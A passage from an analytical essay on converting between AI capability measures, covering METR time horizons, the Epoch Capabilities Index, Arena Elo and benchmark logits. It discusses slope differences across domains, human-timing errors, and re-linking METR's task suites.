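The update also has a second measure, the MCI, which METR models separately from the time horizon. The MCI has its own unit, so the ECI's 4 to 5 points per doubling don't apply to it. An analyst would have to fit the logarithm of the horizon to the MCI, as Ho and colleagues did with C.

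Companies have also begun to track progress by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) looks at Anthropic's loss alongside trends in the ECI. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. METR measures finished models, so two models with the same loss could have very different horizons. Any constant for converting loss to horizon doublings would change whenever reinforcement learning improved.

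*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure (a gap of 5.0 doublings) and 41 times as long as Google's (5.4 doublings).

The constant could still be right even though horizons are shorter on internal tasks than on METR's. If internal tasks were harder by a fixed amount, every horizon would be shorter by the same factor, and a doubling would still be worth the same number of ECI points. The 80% threshold can also explain part of the gap. If 15% of internal tasks were impossible for any model, perhaps because the instructions leave something out, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a slope of 0.84, this would make its 80%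 horizon about five times shorter, which accounts for 2.4 of the 5 doublings.

Naam's finding about growth is a bigger problem for the constant. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, a doubling on real research work takes more than 5 ECI points.

### What a doubling adds to a benchmark score

A horizon doubling adds more logits on benchmarks with steeper slopes. The table assumes 5 ECI points per doubling for WeirdML and ARC-AGI. For WinoGrande, it uses 0.19 units of C, which equal 0.19 logits.

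| Test | Logits per doubling | Elo points per doubling | New score of a model that had 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.19 | 33 | 55% |
| WeirdML | 0.40 | 69 | 60% |
| METR's tasks of one length | 0.58 | 101 | 64% |
| ARC-AGI | 1.05 | 182 | 74% |

The same doubling is worth more than five times as many Elo points on ARC-AGI as on WinoGrande. A statement such as "100 Elo points per doubling" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

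METR's whole suite needs a different calculation because its tasks range from seconds to 30 hours. Suppose they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the 16.7 doublings from one second to 30 hours. Doubling the horizon shifts the success curve one doubling towards longer tasks, so the average score rises by 1/16.7, or 6 percentage points. In the middle of the range, the logarithm of the horizon therefore rises linearly with the percentage score, so the score doesn't need to be converted to logits.

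A doubling adds less to the score near the top of the range, because part of the improvement would show only on tasks longer than any in the suite. With a slope of 0.84, going from 5 to 10 minutes adds 5.9 percentage points, from 1 to 2 hours adds 5.5, and from 12 to 24 hours adds 3.7. A scoring error of two points would therefore change an estimated horizon of a few minutes by about a quarter and one of 12 hours by nearly half.

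### Arena points per doubling

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used Arena ratings to predict benchmark scores. They first fitted a straight line from release date to the Elo ratings of the leading models, then a logistic curve from Elo to each benchmark:

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

The straight line fitted well, with an R² of at least 0.91. The logarithm of the horizon has also risen roughly in a straight line with release date, so Elo and log horizon should be roughly proportional among leading models. Dividing Elo points gained per year by horizon doublings per year would give the number of Elo points per doubling. The good fit is only weak evidence that Elo and horizon are linked, because both rise with time.

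The second step is better evidence that Arena ratings measure something relevant. Pimpale and colleagues tested it on 38 models and six benchmarks, always using earlier models to predict the performance of later ones.

| Predictor | Typical error in predicted score |
|---|---|
| General score from the other benchmarks | 6.8 percentage points |
| Arena Elo | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
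| Release date | 14.6 |

The slope e is a conversion constant, measured in benchmark logits per Arena point. If an Arena point changed the log-odds on a benchmark as much as it does in a vote, e would be 1/173.7 on every benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues let e differ between benchmarks. They also warn that Elo ratings are meaningful only within the pool of models that produced them, so a constant from one period may not apply to another.

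We can roughly estimate how many Arena points one doubling is worth from the leaderboard of 22 November 2026 if we assume the models' horizons. Gemini 4 Carbon led Granite 4.1 8B by 222 points. Suppose that Gemini 4 Carbon has a horizon of 16 hours, the limit of Time Horizon 1.1, and that Granite has GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes. The two models are then 7.9 doublings apart, so each doubling is worth about 28 points. Changing only Gemini 4 Carbon's horizon, to 64 hours, would lower the estimate to 22 points, while changing only Granite's, to 30 minutes, would raise it to 44.

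This is a rough estimate from two models. A proper fit would regress Arena ratings on the base-2 logarithm of the METR horizon for every model that has both, using ratings from a single day with the same style control. Still, all three figures are less than half of the 101 points that a doubling is worth on METR's tasks.

Part of the difference comes from how Arena collects and counts votes. If 35% of votes were ties and 20% of the rest were random, a 100-point gap would appear as 51 points. The prompts probably explain much of the remaining difference. Many chat questions need only a short answer, and a model with a horizon of minutes may answer them about as well as one with a horizon of hours.

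Using 101 points per doubling for Arena would therefore badly understate differences in horizon. Gemini 4 Carbon's 222-point lead over Granite would convert to 2.2 doublings, which would make its horizon less than five times as long as Granite's, compared with 240 times as long under the assumptions above.

### Table of conversion constants

The ranges below come from the alternative slopes, fits and assumptions already described. They are not confidence intervals.

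| Scale | Value of one horizon doubling | Data | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds on METR's tasks | 0.58 logits | Barry's shared slope of 0.84 | 0.42–0.78 |
| Elo points against METR's tasks | 101 points | The same slope | 73–136 |
| Rosetta Stone score C | 0.19 units | Fit by Ho and colleagues to METR's horizons | 0.16–0.19 |
| ECI | 5 points | Comparison by Epoch AI at the index's launch | 3.4–5.5 |
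| WeirdML | 0.40 logits | 5 ECI points and the benchmark's slope | 0.27–0.44 |
| ARC-AGI | 1.05 logits | 5 ECI points and the benchmark's slope | 0.71–1.16 |
| Average score on METR's suite | 6 percentage points | Calculation with evenly spread task lengths | 4–6 |
| Arena Elo | about 28 points | Two models with assumed horizons | 22–44 |

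## When each domain needs its own conversion constant

The figure of 101 Elo points per horizon doubling comes from software tasks, where the slope β is 0.84. In domains where success falls more gently with task length, β is smaller, and the same gain in log-odds lengthens the horizon much more. A gain of one logit on tasks of every length multiplies an AI model's horizon by e^(1/β).

| Slope β | Elo points per doubling | Growth in horizon from one extra logit |
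|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 120 | 2.7 times |
| 0.84 | 101 | 3.3 times |
| 0.50 | 60 | 7.4 times |
| 0.12 | 14 | about 5,000 times |

Suppose an analyst uses METR's constant in a domain where β is 0.5. They would convert a lead of 200 Elo points to two doublings, or a horizon four times as long, when the correct answer is ten times as long.

### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter model from item response theory allows for unequal slopes by giving each question its own discrimination, a, as well as its own difficulty:

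log-odds of success = a × (ability − difficulty)

The Rasch model is the special case in which every slope a is the same. Epoch AI used the two-parameter model to build an index from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks. It set a penalty on large slopes so that 95% of all slopes fell within a factor of 10 of the median, which still allows one question's slope to be 100 times another's.

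When questions have different slopes, the Elo gap between two AI models depends on the question. A lead of one unit of ability equals 174 Elo points on a question whose slope a is 1, but 87 where a is 0.5 and 347 where a is 2. Which question is harder can also depend on the AI model. Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. An AI model with an ability of 1 solves the steeper question 88% of the time and the other 62% of the time, so the steeper one is easier. An AI model with an ability of −1 solves them 12% and 38% of the time, so the steeper one is harder.

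In the two-parameter model, the number of correct answers is not enough to estimate ability, because each correct answer counts in proportion to its question's slope. If one AI model solves only the steep question and another solves only the shallow one, the Rasch model gives both the same ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model, the estimates are 0.86 and −0.86, respectively.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) describes discrimination as the unit of the Rasch scale. Questions that differ in discrimination therefore measure ability in different units.

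A domain has two slopes that matter for conversion. One is β, and the other is the number of logits that success in the domain rises for each unit of general ability, such as an ECI point:

log-odds of success = a × ability − β × ln(human time) + constant

Doubling the horizon then takes 0.693β/a units of ability. If graders marked half of all answers at random, a and β would both roughly halve near 50% success. Elo points per doubling would halve too, but ECI points per doubling would stay the same. A flat slope therefore always changes the conversion to Elo points, but not always the conversion to the ECI.

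### Horizons outside software

METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude are about ten doublings, so an AI model's horizon on software tasks is a poor predictor of its horizon in other domains.

Domains with different levels can share a conversion constant if their slopes are the same. METR's July 2025 study of other domains can't show whether the slopes match, because METR assumed its average software slope for benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage. If an AI model completes 73% of one-hour tasks, that slope gives a horizon of 3.2 hours, while a slope (β) of 0.5 would give 7.4 hours.

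In the same study, human time was only weakly correlated with AI success on video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure there. When β is close to zero, a tiny gain in log-odds changes the horizon enormously, so no useful constant exists.

### A survey of ordinary work

The flattest slopes come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). An AI model wrote realistic examples of 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does. People with experience in each occupation estimated how long the examples would take and rated answers from 41 AI models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers met that standard.

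Success fell by only 0.27 logits for each tenfold increase in the time humans need for a task. Dividing by 2.303 to convert to natural logarithms gives a β of 0.12. The fitted curve pools all 41 AI models and gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Neither horizon is useful for describing the models, because their success rate hardly depends on task length.

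Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each of 22 job families. The table shows six of them.

| Job family | Fall in logits per tenfold rise in time (standard error) | β | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.17 | 20 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.29 (0.06) | 0.13 | 15 |
| Management | 0.28 (0.06) | 0.12 | 15 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.14 (0.07) | 0.06 | 7 |
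| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.06 (0.07) | 0.03 | 3 |
| Legal | −0.07 (0.20) | none | none |

They conclude that the relationship between success and task length differs between labour market domains. Their evidence for differences between job families is weaker than the table suggests, because many of the slopes are imprecise. A standard check, Cochran's Q, adds up the squared distance of each slope from their weighted average, measured in standard errors. The total for the 22 published slopes is about 29. If the true slopes were all equal, it would average about 21 and would reach 29 roughly one time in ten.

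The gap between the survey and METR's tasks is far too large to be chance. METR's slope of 0.84 equals 1.9 logits per tenfold rise in time, seven times the survey's figure. Mertens and colleagues got only 1.08 logits when they refitted METR's data, probably because they fitted one curve to all AI models, and mixing strong and weak models flattens the curve. Mixing doesn't explain the survey's flat slope, because most of its curves for single AI models were no steeper than the pooled curve.

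They considered two other explanations. METR's suite includes very short tasks that the survey lacks, but leaving out the shortest ones only lowered METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. Barry's figures for METR's expert estimates imply that those are typically off by a factor of about 2.

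Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks have more clearly defined solutions. Subject matter can't fully explain the flat slope, because computer and mathematical work had one too. The format may matter as much. Each example was about 150 words and contained all the information needed, and the AI models answered in at most 700 words. A 20-hour job shortened to fit this format may no longer require 20 hours' worth of correct steps. But the word limit could also have had the opposite effect, by lowering success on long tasks that need long answers.

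Horizons in the survey doubled every 2.7 months, faster than the roughly 3.6 months (109 days) on METR's original suite since 2024. But the survey's AI models improved more slowly in log-odds of success, gaining about 0.36 logits a year compared with about 1.9 on METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues warn that doubling times are misleadingly short when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

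The ECI gives a more consistent conversion than Elo. At 14 ECI points a year, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 3.2 points in the survey and 4.2 on METR's original suite, whereas the Elo constants differ by a factor of seven. We would expect this if noisy ratings or a wide mix of difficulties had flattened both slopes together, but one comparison of two growth rates is not enough to establish that they did.

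In the survey, AI models from 2023–2024 and from 2025 had almost the same slope, so one constant can describe progress over time. Large AI models had a steeper slope than small ones (0.32 against 0.23 per tenfold rise) because their advantage was greatest on short tasks. The gap between them in logits therefore varies with task length.

### SWE-bench Verified

A domain can also appear to need its own constant because evaluators measured human time differently. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 AI models on METR's own tasks. If ability grew equally fast on both, a doubling of the horizon on SWE-bench Verified would correspond to 49 Elo points instead of 101.

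The human times on SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. When METR timed people new to the code, they took much longer than these estimates on the easiest issues. In a separate test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

Underestimating how long people take on only the easy tasks exaggerates the growth in AI time horizons. Suppose an issue that takes a newcomer 30 minutes is recorded as 5 minutes, while a four-hour issue is recorded correctly. If AI horizons rise from 30 minutes to four hours, they have doubled three times, but the recorded times would imply 5.6 doublings. That would account for nearly all of the difference between doubling times of 70 and 143 days. AI models may also have improved faster on SWE-bench Verified, so evaluators would need to time the same kind of people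 on both sets of tasks to separate the two causes.

### More than one ability

Separate constants can't account for AI models ranking differently in different domains. In the two-parameter model, an AI model with higher ability has a higher expected score on every test, however much the slopes differ. Ho and colleagues found departures from this pattern that depended on the developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than they predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

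They call this weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension of ability, which its author named "Claudiness" and which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. One ability still explains most of the variation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.81.

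If a Claude model leads a Gemini model on code but trails it on images, the Elo difference between them has opposite signs in the two domains, so no positive constant can convert one difference into the other. The analyst has to estimate a separate ability for each domain.

### Did new tests create the 2024 acceleration?

Unequal discrimination could also distort the trends. The ECI and METR's horizons both began rising faster in 2024. Lewis argues that a shift towards more discriminating tests could have caused both accelerations, in which case they would not be independent signs of faster progress.

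Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculated that their average discrimination in the ECI was about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks, or twice without the penalty Epoch AI applied to the slopes. Adding tests of what reasoning models do best may have changed what the ECI measures, making these models' gains in general ability look larger than they were.

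METR's suite similarly joins two kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are single steps, while most of its longer ones require many steps in a row. Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises success on a 50-step task from 36% to 61%. Lewis notes that progress on METR's suite sped up around when AI models had mastered the single-step tasks and moved on to the longer ones.

The argument has gaps. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope, so steeper benchmarks cause no error as long as their curves have the assumed shape and they measure the same ability. Lewis accepts that the slopes may have risen without distorting the index. Older benchmarks may also seem to have lower slopes only because most AI models in the data score near the top of them. For horizons, a steeper curve changes the task length at which success is 50% only if METR's single logistic curve fits both kinds of task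 badly. In Barry's experiment with Opus 4.6, extra successes on short tasks lowered the horizon. This shows that a poor fit can distort the horizon, but not that it caused the acceleration.

Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures: its mathematics index, the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit these three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. This held for four ways of choosing which models to include. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. One explanation Epoch AI suggests is that companies had not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

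Lewis interprets the same results differently. WeirdML is a single test with a fairly low slope, so a distortion caused by switching to steeper tests would not appear in its results. Epoch AI's checks varied the curves and the choice of AI models but not the benchmarks, so they don't rule out Lewis's explanation.

The timing counts somewhat against reasoning models as the only cause of the speed-up. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score among models without reasoning rose by 0.3 points from March 2023 to February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year. The 0.3-point rise is uncertain because the 90% intervals on the two scores are 7 and 9 points wide. Either better training or new tests could explain a speed-up that began before reasoning models.

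The break is also less certain than its size suggests. When Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI found the same break using ECI estimates that go back to December 2021, but advises caution with those from before 2023.

Progress probably did accelerate, but the ECI and METR's horizons should not count as two independent confirmations of it. The most direct test would be to refit the ECI using only benchmarks released before 2024, although most of these are now too easy to separate the leading AI models. Until someone settles the question, conversions between AI models released after 2024 are safer than conversions that span the break.

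### Choosing between one constant, several and none

An analyst with results on individual tasks can decide as follows.

1. Sort the tasks into domains before looking at the results, and time the same kind of people in each. Otherwise a difference in slopes may only reflect who did the timing.
2. Fit one slope per domain, shared by all AI models, and let each AI model have a different horizon in each domain. Pooling the domains can mislead. In the survey, the pooled slope was 0.27 per tenfold rise, but the weighted average within job families was 0.19, because families with longer tasks also tended to have lower success rates.
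3. Test whether the slopes differ, using Cochran's Q or predictions for unseen families of tasks. If separate slopes don't improve the predictions, use one constant for all the domains.
4. If the slopes do differ, report 120β Elo points per doubling for each domain, with an interval. To convert from the ECI, also measure how many logits each domain gains per ECI point.
5. Report no constant if the interval for β comes close to zero. For office and administrative support, the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 14 Elo points per doubling, so a 100-point gain could mean 7 doublings or several hundred. Success rates at fixed task lengths, such as one hour and eight hours, are more informative.
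6. Compare the ranking of AI models across domains. If it changes by more than chance would explain, report a separate ability for each domain.

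## Matching zero points between ratings and horizons

A conversion constant can turn a 10-point lead on the ECI into a ratio between two horizons, but converting one model's score into hours also requires a zero point. A leaderboard's zero point depends on which models are in the pool, while a time horizon's depends on which people the evaluators timed.

### Joining the scales through common models

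If difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, a straight line links ratings to horizons:

rating = A × log₂(horizon) + B

A is the conversion constant, such as 5 ECI points per doubling. If horizons are in minutes, B is the rating of a model with a one-minute horizon.

A model measured on both scales gives one point on this line. If A is known, one point is enough to calculate B, but any error in that model's measurements carries over to every converted horizon. GPT-5, for example, has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's first suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 214 minutes on the later suite. At 5 points per doubling, Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 converts to 64 hours using the first figure and 99 hours using the second. Using o3 instead, with an ECI of 147.1 and a horizon of 121 minutes on the later suite, gives 84 hours.

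With only one common model, we also can't check whether A is right. Two models give an estimate of A, but a poor one if their scores are close together. From o3 to GPT-5, the ECI rises by 2.9 points and the horizon by 0.82 doublings, which implies that A is 3.5 points per doubling and that Fable 5.2 has a horizon of about 400 hours. At the two ends of o3's 90% interval on the ECI, A would be 5.7 or 1.8.

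An analyst therefore needs several models that have both a rating and a horizon, spread over a wide range of ability and preferably from different companies. With three or more, the analyst can check whether the points lie near a line. Leaving out each model in turn and refitting the line shows how much the converted horizons depend on any one model.

Tasks can also link two scales. If rated models attempt tasks with known human times, an analyst can estimate model abilities and task difficulties together, then find the human time at which difficulty equals a model's ability. *BRIDGE* used METR's timed tasks this way to predict human times on other benchmarks. A single common task is not enough either, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Arena's votes have no right answers or human times, so an analyst has to link its ratings through models.

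### How ratings drift when the pool changes

Many rating systems keep the average rating at a fixed number. Suppose four models average 1,000 points and a fifth is added with a rating of 1,400. The average rises to 1,080, so the analyst has to subtract 80 points from every model to bring the average back to 1,000, even though the four older models haven't changed. Removing a weak model also lowers the ratings of those that remain.

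This drift can hide progress. If the average ability in the pool rises by 60 points a year and the best model's by 100, the best published rating rises by only 40. An analyst who converted those 40 points into horizon doublings would find less than half the true number.

Ratings that change after every game can drift for another reason. If both players have the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so games don't change the total. A chess player who joins with 1,200 points and retires with 1,800 takes 600 points out of the pool, so the same level of skill then gets a lower rating. If newcomers start too high and leave with fewer points than they started with, ratings inflate instead.

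Re-anchoring corrects such a shift by using the models rated both before and after it. If three unchanged models have dropped by 48, 50 and 52 points, adding 50 to every new rating restores the old zero point. But if the gaps between those models have also shrunk, say from 200 points to 150, the unit has changed too, and adding a constant isn't enough. An analyst with only one common model can't detect a change in the gaps. Retiring models from a leaderboard leaves fewer that can link its new ratings to its old ones.

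The ECI avoids drift in the pool's average by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Together they set both the zero point and the unit:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)/(C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Here C is a model's capability before rescaling. Epoch AI refits all the capabilities together when it adds data, so the gap in C between the two anchors can change while their published scores stay fixed. If new results widened that gap by 5%, a model at 140 would drop to 139.5 and one at 174 to 171.9. The models furthest from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which now include all the leading ones, would move the most. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two anchors.

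### Whose time the horizon measures

Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared their times with the maintainers' times.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |

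The contractors took about 12 times as long as the maintainers (geometric mean), a difference of 3.6 doublings. A ten-hour horizon in contractors' time would be about 50 minutes in maintainers' time. At 5 points per doubling, confusing the two would cause an error of 18 ECI points.

AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, yet the models failed it in about 30 attempts. The models knew the tools, which contractors often didn't, but struggled with the context of a real codebase. Four issues are too few for a reliable ratio. The 113 minutes for issue 8 is also probably too short, because the contractor's solution still needed changes.

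The ratio also varied between issues, which affects growth as well as level. From issue 1 to issue 8, maintainers' time doubles twice, from 5 to 20 minutes, but contractors' time rises by only half a doubling, from 81 to 113 minutes.

Other horizon measures are based on different people. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. METR's contractors had about five years of experience on average and could use AI tools on the RE-Bench tasks. The two sets of horizons use the same unit, but an analyst has to link them through models measured on both before comparing their levels.

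### The horizon of the people METR timed

Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because contractors earned more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to a task they were more likely to finish, and some lacked the expertise for a particular task.

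*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless uses these results to define a horizon relative to people, which is the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than the people did. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The crossing point is a very unstable zero point. If people have horizon h_P and slope β_P, and the model has h_M and β_M, the curves cross where

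ln t = (β_M ln h_M − β_P ln h_P)/(β_M − β_P)

When the slopes are similar, the denominator is close to zero and a small error changes the answer enormously. For example, if the human horizon is 90 minutes with a slope of 0.56 and the model's horizon is 289 minutes, the curves cross at 73 hours with a model slope of 0.8, but at about 6,800 years with a slope of 0.6. According to a comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point would be only 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

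### Timing only successful attempts

METR excludes failed attempts from its human completion times because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom or interruptions. But the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up, so the remaining times are too short.

If everyone stopped after eight hours and people's times varied as much as Barry estimated for single attempts, a task that typically takes one hour would still be recorded at about one hour. A ten-hour task would be recorded at 4.6 hours, and a 20-hour task at 5.5 hours. These two tasks differ by a full doubling in true length but by only a quarter of a doubling in recorded length. Kwa and colleagues expect the problem to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and say they may therefore be underestimating the pace of progress.

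An analyst could instead treat a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. This would lengthen the recorded times, according to a note METR published in January 2026. Averaging people's times with the arithmetic mean would lengthen them by about 25%, while timing the best engineers would shorten them.

### Constant errors and errors that grow with length

In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, a systematic timing error changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 6 ECI points at 5 points per doubling.

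The algebra explains why growth changes so little. If every recorded time is c times the true time, every horizon is also c times too long:

log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂ c

The number of doublings between two models is the difference between the base-2 logarithms of their time horizons, so log₂ c cancels. The doubling time and the slope β stay the same, and only the zero point B changes. But random errors in individual times can also affect the slope, as the check on difficulty showed.

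Now suppose that the error depends on task length, so that recorded time = c × (true time)^k. Then

log₂(recorded horizon) = k × log₂(true horizon) + log₂ c

The constant c still cancels, but k multiplies every difference. If k is 0.9, ten true doublings appear as nine, and the measured doubling time is 11% too long.

METR's note argues that such errors would have little effect on the long-run trend, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR timed the shortest tasks correctly but recorded the longest at half their true length, it would lose only one doubling, which makes k about 0.92. The argument is weaker for recent progress. If horizons rose from 1 hour to 16 hours, and METR timed 1-hour tasks correctly but recorded 16-hour tasks at half their true length, it would measure three doublings instead of four and a doubling time a third too long.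 Tom Cunningham, also at METR, warns that the organisation could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because most of its longer tasks have no human timings. In Time Horizon 1.1, people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

A conversion to Elo points can still be correct despite the error in growth, but only if the conversion constant and the horizons come from the same human times. Replacing true times with recorded ones changes the slope from β to β/k, so each recorded doubling is worth 1/k times as many points. If k is 0.9, there are fewer recorded doublings, but each is worth 112 points instead of 101, so the total is correct.

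For forecasts, an error in the growth rate is usually much worse than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, models will reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, whereas making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

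### Re-linking METR's first suite to Time Horizon 1.1

When METR replaced its first suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73, so 102 tasks stayed the same. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and its announcement lists both the old and new values for seven of them. These pairs let us compare ways of linking the suites. All figures in the table are in minutes.

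| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Converted using GPT-5 alone | Converted using a line through all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 13 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 87 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 133 | 95 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 146 | 106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 214 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 448 | 439 |

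GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, so an analyst who used it as the only link would multiply every old horizon by 1.55. That would make GPT-4 1106's horizon 3.7 times too long. Using GPT-4 1106 as the only link would make GPT-5's horizon too short by the same factor.

Averaging the changes doesn't solve the problem. The seven horizons fell by only 4% on average, because decreases for the weak models cancelled increases for the strong ones. The unit changed as well. In a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the horizons, one doubling on the first suite corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the second, and horizons of about an hour stay the same. The line is within a factor of 1.5 of all seven new horizons.

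The change in unit also affects the trend. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, or 1.26 times as many doublings a year. The new figure is within the old margin of error, but METR points out that those margins describe how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a smaller change would be expected.

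METR also checked whether the new software had caused the changes. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and two horizons rose while three fell. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both versions, the differences were very small. METR concludes that the changes came mainly from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. To extend the trend back to 2019, it combined their horizons from the old suite with newer models' horizons from the new one, which gave the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. This assumes that very short horizons would be the same on both suites. That is plausible, because both contain 66 single-step tasks, but METR would need to run a model with a horizon that short on both suites to check. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks,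 so comparing their horizons with those from Time Horizon 1.1 requires another link, through models that METR has run on both.

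## Working out horizon growth from ability growth

The zero point affects where a converted trend starts but not how fast it grows. Time horizons grow exponentially if ability rises steadily over time, difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time, and the horizon slope β stays the same from one AI model to the next. If one of these conditions fails, growth can be faster or slower than exponential, and a falling β can make horizons infinite within a few years.

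### The proof

Let a be the best model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task. If difficulty is linear in log human time, the model's log-odds on a task of t minutes are a − β ln t. The horizon h is the length at which these log-odds are zero, so

ln h = a/β

Now let a start at a₀ and rise by g logits a year. After y years,

ln h = (a₀ + gy)/β, so h = h₀e^(gy/β)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start. If g and β are constant, this is exponential growth with a doubling time of β ln 2/g years. With METR's shared slope of 0.84, a doubling time of 3.6 months means that ability rises by 1.9 logits a year, or about 340 Elo points.

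Conversely, if horizons grow exponentially and the other two conditions hold, ability must be rising linearly. If difficulty is not linear in ln h, the yearly growth in ln h equals the yearly growth in ability divided by the slope of the difficulty curve at the current horizon. A flatter difficulty curve can therefore offset slower ability growth, so an exponential trend doesn't prove that all three conditions hold.

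*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives exponential horizon growth from the error rate on single steps. If each step of a task fails with probability ε and any failure ruins the task, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the horizon from about 69 steps to 138. Error rates typically follow a power law in training compute, so if compute grows exponentially, the error rate falls exponentially and the horizon rises exponentially. For small error rates, the log-odds of completing one step are about ln(1/ε), so steady growth in log-odds again produces exponential growth in horizons. The derivation relies on Ord's original assumption of a constant risk of failure, which fits METR's data only roughly.

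METR's choice of tasks turns linear gains in score into exponential gains in horizon. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the fitting method may have produced the exponential trend by itself, since the same trend appears when horizons are estimated from each model's overall score, with the same slope for every model. A METR employee replied in the comments that replacing the logistic curve with a straight line also gave exponential growth. The employee gave two main reasons for the trend: METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and models' raw scores have risen roughly linearly. On such a suite, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to the score, so a gain of 20 points a year means about 3.3 doublings a year. Nothing in the method forces the scores to keep rising, however, and Nguyen and Fithian add that release dates aren't used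 to fit the horizons.

### When the difficulty curve bends

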